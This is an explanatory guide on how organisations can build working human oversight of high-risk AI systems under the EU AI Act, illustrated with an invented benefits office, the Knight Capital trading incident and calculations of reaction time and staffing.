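# Designing human oversight of AI systems that deployers can operate

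## What human oversight requires and who must provide it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch it while it is in use, understand it well enough to notice when something goes wrong, and can change or halt what it does. It guards against the errors that remain after design and testing. In the European Union, the main legal source is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services such as public benefits. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use high-risk systems.

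### The parties, and an invented benefits office

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge (Article 3(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*). A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. An authority that builds a tool in-house and runs it under its own name is both. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties later under Article 25(1), for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

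The third party is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and intervene. "Overseer" is short for the Act's phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned."

The running example is an invented benefits office, with invented figures. The office pays a means-tested benefit and uses a tool, bought from a software company, that compares claims with other records and recommends suspending 120 of them each working day. Suspensions take effect at a payment run at 18:00. Three caseworkers each have five hours a day to review the recommendations. If the tool wrongly recommends a suspension and nobody notices, a household does not get money it is entitled to. The software company is the provider, the office is the deployer, and the caseworkers are the overseers.

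The Act exempts some systems that perform a merely preparatory task from high-risk status. The office could not use this exemption for a tool that recommends suspending a particular claim if the final guidelines keep the reading in the European Commission's May 2026 draft. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft treats a specific recommendation as playing a "decisive role", which takes it outside the exemption. A tool that points a caseworker to the relevant records could still count as preparatory.

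### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives its overseers, who work for the deployer, certain abilities. In the version given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 4 lists these abilities in points (a) to (e).

The first ability is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation for anomalies and deal with them. In the benefits office, this might mean knowing that the tool works poorly for people with irregular earnings, and noticing when the number of recommendations jumps from 120 to 400 one morning.

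Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A caseworker shows this bias by accepting a wrong suspension because the tool recommended it, or by not looking into a strange claim because the tool didn't flag it. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the office's tool does. The requirement is weak, though, because overseers can be aware of the bias without resisting it. A warning notice on the login page might satisfy a minimal reading of the text without changing any decisions.

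Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the tool gives a claim a score of 80, and the score only ranks claims against each other. A caseworker who takes it to mean an 80 per cent chance that the claimant is not entitled will misjudge the file, however carefully they read it.

The fourth letter covers intervention in a single case. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these verbs, which are easy to confuse. To disregard an output is to leave it unused. To override it is to replace it with a human decision that takes effect. For example, the caseworker changes "suspend" to "continue", and the 18:00 run pays the claim. To reverse an output is to undo it after it has taken effect, together with its consequences where possible. By the next morning,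 that may require an emergency payment and a letter to a landlord as well as a database correction. Disregarding an output works only if an unused recommendation has no effect. If the payment run picks up every recommendation that nobody has changed, a caseworker who ignores one lets it through.

Last, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act also doesn't define "safe state". A workable definition is a state in which neither the halted system nor the process that depended on it causes further harm. For the office, a stop that also froze the payment run would not meet that definition, because nobody would be paid.

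All the listed abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where this rule is disproportionate under the law. For other systems, Article 14 does not specify how many people, how much time or how many caught errors are enough.

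### What the provider builds and what the deployer supplies

Article 14(3) recognises two types of oversight measure and allows either or both. Under point (a), the provider identifies measures and builds them into the system before placing it on the market, when this is technically feasible. Under point (b), the provider identifies measures that are appropriate for the deployer to implement. The software company selling the benefits tool therefore cannot just tell customers to supervise it properly, and the office does not have to work out its own oversight measures from scratch.

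The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A person can have some of these without the others. A caseworker who knows benefits law thoroughly but needs a manager's signature to continue a payment has competence but no authority. Another who is allowed to change any decision, but has to answer a telephone queue during the same hours, lacks support.

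Applied to the invented office, the split might look like this.

| Ability | The provider could supply | The office would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A list of known weak spots; an alarm for unusual daily totals | Someone who responds to the alarm |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the evidence before the recommendation | Training, and work targets that do not reward quick agreement |
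| Interpret | The reasons behind each recommendation and the meaning of the score | Caseworkers who know the benefit rules |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Controls that change the outcome in the payment system | Permission to use them, and hours for review |
| Stop | A control that halts new suspensions while payments go on | A named person with authority to use it on every shift |

Oversight needs both the measures built into the system and those the deployer carries out. An override button works only if the caseworker has permission to press it and the payment system responds to it. The provider describes the oversight measures in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out those measures.

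That freedom lets a provider meet much of its own burden on paper by writing demanding measures for its customers, such as requiring a qualified person to examine every recommendation in full. The benefits office then has to find the staff hours. Point (b) offers some protection because the measures must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and an instruction that no ordinary benefits office could staff is hard to call appropriate. Nobody has yet tested that argument under the Act, and an office does better to raise it before signing the contract.

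Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to monitor the system beyond single cases. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act). The overseer can stop the system, but the organisation also has a legal duty to do so when there may be such a risk, so the benefits office would need a way to work without the tool.

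### Deciding inside a process and supervising it from outside

The duty to assign overseers does not specify where in the process they stand. People use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" for this, but loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by itself, but the person can step in to prevent or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

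In the benefits office, the caseworkers are gates if a recommendation still unopened at 18:00 waits for them, and switches if the payment run suspends the claim anyway. Both designs use a hold, a delay during which an output has no effect until a person releases it or a set time passes. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two designs on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, which the scale presents as one more increment.

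Their treatment of time is also useful for the office. Supervision is live if a person can intervene before the output takes effect. If recommendations arrive at nine and someone reviews them at three, that is still live supervision, because nothing takes effect until six. A weekly audit of past suspensions happens after the fact, so it can improve next week's recommendations but doesn't help a claimant who has already lost a payment. People can also supervise in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them with experience. For instance, the office might bar the tool from recommending suspension based only on a single mismatched record.

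Oversight can fail whether a person must approve each decision or only supervises the system and can switch it off. A caseworker who must click "approve" 120 times is essential to the process but may contribute no judgement, which Baum and Laux call rubber-stamping. Failure is harder to notice when the person only supervises. Supervising a process that runs well without you demands sustained attention and gives little practice, one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An overseer may also watch attentively but be unable to act before the deadline. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in September 2026. It found the mere presence of a human insufficient and wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, as Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop*. Crick, a scientific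 adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, draws on engineering to add that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act in the time available.

Independence is the hardest of these to check from outside. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement without the system. A caseworker who works out the entitlement from the claimant's payslips could have done so. But after two years of learning to assess claims the way the tool does, a caseworker may no longer be able to judge them independently, and may not know it.

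Baum and Laux conclude that oversight in the legal sense is always a switch. On their account, an overseer is someone who is prepared and in a position to substantially reduce the risks through monitoring and intervention. But the Act's article on human oversight also contains a gate, the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux say they are not setting out to interpret the Act's own terms. The distinction is more useful for designing oversight than for testing what the law counts as oversight, because gates and switches fail in different ways and need different remedies.

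They allow that one person may hold both roles, and a small office may have no alternative. The caseworkers who decide on the 120 claims are also the people best placed to notice that the tool has started to misfire, but they are then judging a process they take part in. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which someone who does not handle the daily cases looks at the patterns across them, and the system shows where caseworkers disagree with an independent benchmark. A team leader could provide the second layer by reviewing a week's suspensions together. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a compatible position in a non-binding guide to Article 14. It considers human involvement in every decision cycle often impossible or undesirable, and holds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more checking and governance it needs.

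### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the oversight duties for high-risk systems are law but not yet enforceable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, including the benefits tool, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products under Annex I. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change in Article 14 itself, so the abilities are the same as before.

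An EU law can be "in force" before its duties are "applicable", and the two terms are often confused. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law often enters into force at the start of a transition period, and that a regulator can enforce a duty only from its date of application. Regardless of these dates, the benefits office must already follow other laws, including data protection rules on automated decisions.

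According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act applies to systems that were on the market before the new dates only if someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives the same date for public authorities, but Mayer Brown calls it unclear whether the postponement affects their deadlines. A public authority that bought its tool in 2026 might therefore have until 2030. It would be unwise to plan on that, because suppliers update software often and one large redesign could end the grace period early.

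### The draft European standard

Article 14 gives little detail on how to build any of this, and technical standards are supposed to provide it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the review as substantive.

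The standard for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It is mainly for providers, according to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and covers all sectors. The full text is for sale, but DIN has put the contents list online for free. The headings show which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires.

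The clauses divide oversight measures into three classes: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state each have their own clause, so a deployer can reasonably ask a supplier about each one by name. The risk management clauses cover the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 mentions. A separate part covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with headings for conditions on those measures, limitations on residual risk, and notifications.

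prEN 18229-3 is still a draft after the German enquiry. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date, reported in its timeline of 21 October 2026 that one harmonised standard under the Act had been published and the rest were still under development. The published standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The next step for prEN 18229-3 could be short, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes its enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. If the measure covers this draft, the first published edition may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

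EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the oversight standard might take. In late October 2025 its enquiry was still a few weeks off, and the Official Journal reference came a little under a year later, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same speed, the oversight standard would gain legal effect in the summer of 2027, a few months before the Annex III duties apply. One case is weak evidence, however, and the standards programme as a whole already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), also asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are developed.

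Deployers who have to buy or configure a system before then can work from Article 14 and national guidance. The AESIA guide is especially relevant to a benefits office because one of its two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid. The guide dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus, and AESIA intends to revise it as the standards develop.

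## Why a read-only dashboard is not enough

A read-only dashboard shows what a system is doing but gives the viewer no way to change it. It can help with point (a) of Article 14(4), which covers monitoring a system and detecting anomalies. Engineers have plenty of guidance on building one, and almost all the practices in aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to Article 14, relate to monitoring. But even an excellent read-only dashboard doesn't let a deployer override an output or stop the system, which are the powers in points (d) and (e) that prevent harm. AESIA considers that these two requirements "absolutely determine the level of human oversight".

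### The six steps of an intervention

An intervention has six steps: a sign of the fault appears, someone notices it, works out what it means, decides what to do, acts, and confirms that the action had the intended effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides, intervenes and returns to monitoring. The six-step version separates the sign's appearance from someone noticing it and makes confirmation its own step, so it is easier to see where a read-only dashboard stops helping.

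Suppose the file of employer-reported wages loads twice one morning in the hypothetical benefits office. Forty of the day's 120 recommended suspensions are now based on doubled earnings. The caseworkers have a read-only screen that lists every recommendation and its reasons.

| Step | In the invented office | What a read-only dashboard contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A sign appears | Forty claims show exactly twice last month's earnings | A lot, if it displays the earnings as well as the recommendation |
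| Someone notices | A caseworker spots the pattern at 11:00 | Some help, through sorting, colour or an alert |
| Someone understands | The caseworker traces it to the wage file by 11:30 | Some help, if it shows where each figure came from |
| Someone decides | The forty suspensions should not go ahead | Little, beyond a reminder of the office's rules |
| Someone acts | The forty suspensions must not take effect at 18:00 | Nothing |
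| Someone confirms | The office checks that the forty households will be paid | Some help, but only if it also draws on the payment system |

By 11:30 the caseworker knows what is wrong and has six and a half hours to prevent the harm, but can only email the payments team. At 18:00 forty households lose their payment because of the error, and the payments team doesn't open the email until the next morning.

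A dashboard doesn't guarantee the first three steps either. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection and name three preconditions. The relevant information has to be available, which it isn't if it arrives late or is scattered across several systems. The overseer then has to be able to pick it out and interpret it correctly. Better screen design can improve all three. Intervention has two further preconditions. The overseer needs the capability to act, including authority, skill and willingness, and a suitable action has to be feasible at that moment. A provider could refine the dashboard without improving either.

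In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says people often wrongly assume that operators have suitable ways to override a system. Interfaces often lack clear or responsive controls, and many systems give automation priority over manual input. As a result, people can be "formally involved but functionally unable" to oversee the system.

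### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. People can reliably avert a harm if some action would avert it, they know about both the harm and the action, they can carry out the action, and they want to.

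Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and a read-only dashboard provides none. Sterz and colleagues say that being a "mere observer" is not enough, because an observer can only watch the harm happen. They also exclude "pseudo-options", which seem to give influence but change nothing, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A comment box on the benefits office's dashboard would be a pseudo-option if nobody read the comments before the payment run. An option that works still counts even if it is unattractive, such as an expensive halt to a whole production line.

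How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls. For a tool that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee, the overseer might only need to be able to disregard or overwrite the result and report problems to the provider.

People can lack causal power even when their role sounds important. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

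Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. A dashboard is most useful here, but overseers need to know more than the state of the system. They also need to know which interventions exist and what each would lead to, which a screen with no controls is unlikely to show. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which can be just as important. In the invented office, the fault was in the input, so a dashboard that showed only scores and recommendations would have hidden it.

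Self-control, in this account, is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A dashboard can make this worse if watching it is the whole job. Alerts help, but someone has to decide in advance what should trigger them.

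Fitting intentions are the hardest to influence through a screen. An overseer might be unmotivated or have a conflicting interest, such as a target for closing cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, says that designers may be unable to prevent this, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. It also links causal power to seeing one's own contribution as meaningful. If that is right, a caseworker whose warnings never change a payment may eventually stop looking for errors, so the lack of control would weaken monitoring too.

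Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three of the four conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. Someone who can only watch is therefore not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if their job description makes them the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A deployer risks creating this illusion if it appoints an overseer who can only view a dashboard.

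The account is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how effective oversight must be in a given setting. This makes the account hard to apply to borderline cases, such as a control that works but takes twenty minutes. The missing threshold matters less for a dashboard that gives overseers no way to act, because they would have no causal power and so could not meet any threshold.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

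Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions while senior staff watched them grow. The software was conventional trading software, not an AI system, but the case shows what happens when people can see a fault on a monitoring tool that has no connection to the controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

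The fault was in a router, a program that took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them, and no second person checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function, so the function could no longer detect when an order was complete.

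The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error. A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The reaction window, the time between the first detectable sign and the harm, was almost an hour and a half, but nobody used it.

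When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders for 212 customer orders and kept sending them after the customer orders had been filled. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders, according to the SEC's press release (2013). The SEC's order gives the figure as 4 million executions (completed trades) covering more than 397 million shares, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

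Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after the trades had taken place, and senior staff saw a large volume building up in one account as the market opened. According to the SEC, PMON "relied entirely on human monitoring" and produced no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure. It didn't display account limits, so a viewer had to know already that this account's limit was $2 million. PMON also lagged and produced inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

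Most importantly, Knight had not linked PMON to order entry, so exceeding a limit on PMON did not block the next order. The firm was capable of building automatic controls, because one of its trading groups already had systems that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight's staff still struggled after they noticed the problem. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The team might have caught the mistake sooner with a reliable way to check the effect of each action,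 but PMON's figures were late and inaccurate.

Knight supports automatic limits at least as strongly as it supports human intervention. Nobody can review 1,500 trades a second, and the SEC mainly criticized Knight for lacking automatic controls to block bad orders before they reached the market. But people could have disconnected the router. They did eventually stop the orders, so they had some way to do it. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

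Knight had missed this weakness in its own reviews. The rule Knight broke requires brokers to control their market access and review those controls regularly. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering that PMON could not block orders that would exceed a limit. Any dashboard that displays its data correctly will pass this kind of review, because displaying data is all it is meant to do.

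The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls and procedures comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive had believed the controls complied. It still found the certificate defective, because having processes doesn't establish that the controls are reasonably designed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar error. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for its violations as a whole. A deployer that writes "we have a human oversight process" in its compliance file likewise states only that a process exists.

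### What read-only views are good for

Read-only views are still useful because some faults appear only when someone looks at many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight from a systemic layer, where people study aggregate data over days or weeks, and a compliance layer, where people enforce legal and contractual duties. Drift (the gradual decline of a system's performance as conditions change) and unequal treatment of different groups belong mainly in the systemic layer.

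In the invented office, successful appeals by people with irregular earnings might rise from 4 to 9 per 100 suspensions over six months. An analyst with a read-only report could spot this rise, which no caseworker would see in a day's files. The remedy would be to retrain the tool or stop using it for that group, so the analyst doesn't need a button that changes tonight's payments.

Security is another reason to keep some people's access read-only. SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people with privileged access to a system that also audits them may block the audit or alter its records (reproduced in CSF Tools, *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*). Read-only access reduces that danger, for instance by preventing someone from deleting records to hide malicious activity (myctrl.tools,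 *AU-9(6) Read-Only Access*). The catalogue's control on separation of duties likewise keeps the staff who administer access from also administering the audit (Open Security Architecture, *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*).

These are good reasons to protect the log, but they don't justify denying the overseer an override. A caseworker can be allowed to put a suspension on hold but not to edit the record of that decision. An auditor can read the record without being able to change a claim. The auditor then remains independent of the operator, and the caseworker can still intervene.

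A more direct argument against giving overseers controls is that few people should be able to change a live system. Knight's technicians were able to change the router during the crisis, and when they did, they spread the fault to seven more servers. NIST's principle of least privilege, as worded in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, allows users only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Intervening is one of an overseer's tasks, so the principle supports giving them a control that does that and little else. A caseworker needs to be able to put a suspension on hold, but doesn't need to edit the tool's code or change its thresholds.

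It is less clear how to organise the monitoring itself. In presenting its report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) lists among the open questions how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. A deployer has to choose a review schedule without an established norm, and should record its reasons.

### When a dashboard is enough

A dashboard is enough when whoever watches it can reach a named person who can act within the reaction window. The control doesn't have to be on the same screen. Baum and Laux describe the classic case of live supervision as a person watching a dashboard "with capacity for immediate intervention", and that capacity could be a telephone call to someone with the right access. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says the procedure has to let a person intervene before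 the organisation applies the decision to the individual.

Suppose the team leader in the invented office has a read-only screen of daily totals. One morning the screen shows 400 recommended suspensions instead of the usual 120. The team leader calls the payments manager, who can remove all new suspensions from the run until 17:45 and does so by 10:00. The dashboard is adequate for this fault, but it would not be if the totals updated only overnight, if the payments manager went on leave without a deputy, or if nobody had agreed how large a jump justifies a call.

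How quickly someone must act can differ between two faults in the same system. A monthly report to a manager with authority to restrict the tool may be quick enough to limit the harm from the slow rise in successful appeals. With the doubled wage file, the same report would arrive weeks after the households had missed their payments. A deployer therefore has to ask whether someone can act in time for each kind of fault it expects, and a single "monitoring" entry in a risk register won't answer that.

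Sometimes a system acts too fast for any person to correct it live. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. People then have to supervise the system in advance, for instance by adjusting its sensitivity or trigger distance.

### Two screens for the benefits office

In the doubled wage file example, adding one control makes the office's screen useful. The second version displays the same 120 recommendations with the same reasons, but it also lets the office hold a suspension, which keeps the household in the payment run.

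At 11:35 the caseworker selects the forty affected claims and holds them. The payment system returns a list of the claims it will now pay at 18:00, which includes only 38 of the forty. The caseworker calls the payments team, which finds that two claims have a second block from an earlier error and removes it before noon. All forty households get their money. The caseworker had the same information and made the same judgement as with the read-only screen, but this time the office could act on it. The caseworker could also see from the returned list that two claims had failed, which a "hold successful" message would have hidden.

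The second screen also fails if it stores the hold in the tool's own database and the payment run never reads that database. The button is then a pseudo-option, which is worse than no button because the caseworker will stop looking for another way to prevent the suspension. If the suspension was right, a hold means the office pays money that it may have to recover. Someone has to review and decide each held claim.

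A working control also does not guarantee that people will use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines limited their ability to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

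### A short test for any oversight measure

Four questions will expose most measures that only look like oversight:

1. **Who can change what?** The answer should name a role, a deputy, and the output or part of the system that they can change.
2. **From which screen?** A telephone or a separate program also counts, provided the person has access to it during the shift.
3. **By when?** The answer should be a time before the harm occurs, such as 17:45 for an 18:00 payment run.
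4. **How do they know it worked?** The evidence should come from the place where the effect occurs, which for the benefits office is the payment system.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a fuller list, including easily accessible override controls, measurement of operators' average reaction time, a record of every override, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS wrote it for self-assessment by EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance tool. It has no item on confirming that a particular override took effect, so the fourth question is still worth asking.

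Claims about an oversight measure are unverified until someone tests it, and the presence of an "approval widget" is not enough to show that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the world, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the situation recovers.

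Suppose a supplier offers the invented office "full human oversight through a real-time dashboard with alerts and a feedback button". The office asks what the button does and learns that it opens a support ticket, which the supplier answers within two working days. The supplier can then change the recommendation, but the 18:00 run will already have stopped the payment. The offer fails on the third question, and the office can ask for a hold before it signs the contract.

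## Working out how much time and staff an intervention needs

A control that works is useful only if someone can use it before the harm occurs. A deployer can check this before the system goes live, in four steps:

1. List the ways the system can cause harm.
2. For each harm, find the moment when it becomes hard to undo.
3. Estimate the reaction window, from the first detectable sign to that moment.
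4. Choose a measure that fits into the window.

The risk management clauses of the draft European standard seem to follow a similar order, judging by the contents list from DIN.

For the invented benefits office, the result might look like this.

| Harm | Hard to undo after | First detectable sign | Window | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misjudges one claim | 18:00 payment run | The recommendation appears at 9:00 | 9 hours | A caseworker reviews the file |
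| The wage file loads twice and forty suspensions are wrong | 18:00 payment run | The second copy loads at 8:00 | 10 hours | An automatic check on the file, and a hold on all forty |
| The tool slowly gets worse for people with irregular earnings | No single moment, but each week adds more wrong suspensions | Successful appeals rise | Weeks | A monthly analysis |

Filling in the second column takes judgement. An emergency payment the next morning repairs most of the damage for many households, but not for one whose rent was due that night. The office can't tell these households apart in advance, so it uses 18:00 for all of them. The practical deadline may also be earlier than the harm. Because the payments manager's cut-off is 17:45, every window that depends on the manager is fifteen minutes shorter.

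### The time rule

An intervention succeeds only if all its stages fit into the window:

time to detect + notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < reaction window

Detecting means that the system or an automatic check picks up the sign and displays it for a person to notice. With the doubled wage file, the sign took an hour to reach the caseworkers' screen, and it took two more hours for one of them to spot the pattern. Understanding it took 30 minutes, deciding and acting took five, and the hold took another 25 to cover all forty claims. Noticing took half of the four-hour total. The office had time to spare, but it would have failed if the caseworkers had started their reviews at 16:00.

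Chemical engineers use the same rule. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, call the window the "process safety time" and require an operator to detect, understand, decide and act within it. They estimate it by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by how fast the process moves from one to the other, then check the estimate in a simulation.

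One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a gas compressor that normally runs at 62°C, has an alarm at 80°C and must not exceed 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes to respond after the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for alarms that count as a safety layer, from Publication 191, an alarm guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The response times they calculated for the compressor and two other faults were all well below that minimum, so they concluded that these alarms could not count as protection.

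Setting the alarm earlier would lengthen the window, and *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, advises choosing alarm levels that leave operators time to respond. But at the invented rate, a 20-minute window would need an alarm at 40°C, which is below the compressor's normal temperature, so the alarm would always be on. A deployer that lowers an alert threshold to gain time can run into the same problem.

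### Staffing the benefits office

The time rule applies to one fault at a time, so the office also has to check whether its staff can handle all the cases that arrive within the same window. The three caseworkers have five hours each, or 900 minutes in total, which allows 7.5 minutes for each of the 120 recommendations.

Suppose the office times caseworkers as they work out entitlements from payslips, and finds that a careful review takes 12 minutes on average. The team can then review 75 of the day's 120 recommendations, leaving 45 unreviewed. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 22 households a week lose a payment in error without anyone having looked at their file. The caseworkers might instead rush through all 120, which would be harder to notice because the office's figures would show every file as reviewed.

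The office could hold the 45 suspensions until someone reviews them. No one would lose money by mistake, but on the same assumption, about 40 of the 45 suspensions were right, so the office would be paying people who are not entitled. Recovering that money later from low-income households causes hardship too. The backlog would grow by 45 claims every working day and reach 900 after four weeks, which is twelve days of work for the whole team. Holding suspensions is therefore suitable for a bad day or a week of staff illness, but not for a permanent staff shortage.

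The office could reduce the staff time needed by having the tool recommend suspending only the 75 highest-ranked claims. Some overpayments would then continue unflagged, but every suspension would have had a proper review. The office would also need to check that the ranking is reliable, since the tool might rank people with irregular earnings too high. Seventy-five reviews would use all 900 minutes, so a target of 65 would be safer.

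Adding staff is the only option that keeps all 120 recommendations and lets the office review them on the same day. The reviews take 24 hours in total, which is 4.8 people at five hours each. Five caseworkers would have an hour to spare between them. If one of them is ill, the other four can do only 100 reviews, leaving 20 claims, so the office needs a sixth trained person or a rule for holding the remainder.

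On a morning when the tool recommends 400 suspensions, reviewing them would take 80 hours, or sixteen caseworkers, more than any realistic team could manage. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, a guide for hazardous plants, assesses staffing by working through scenarios, including events that create so much work that the team may struggle to detect or diagnose the next problem. In the office, a doubled wage file would be much harder to spot among 400 recommendations than among 120. The sensible plan is to hold all the recommendations first and look for the cause of the surge, rather than try to review each claim.

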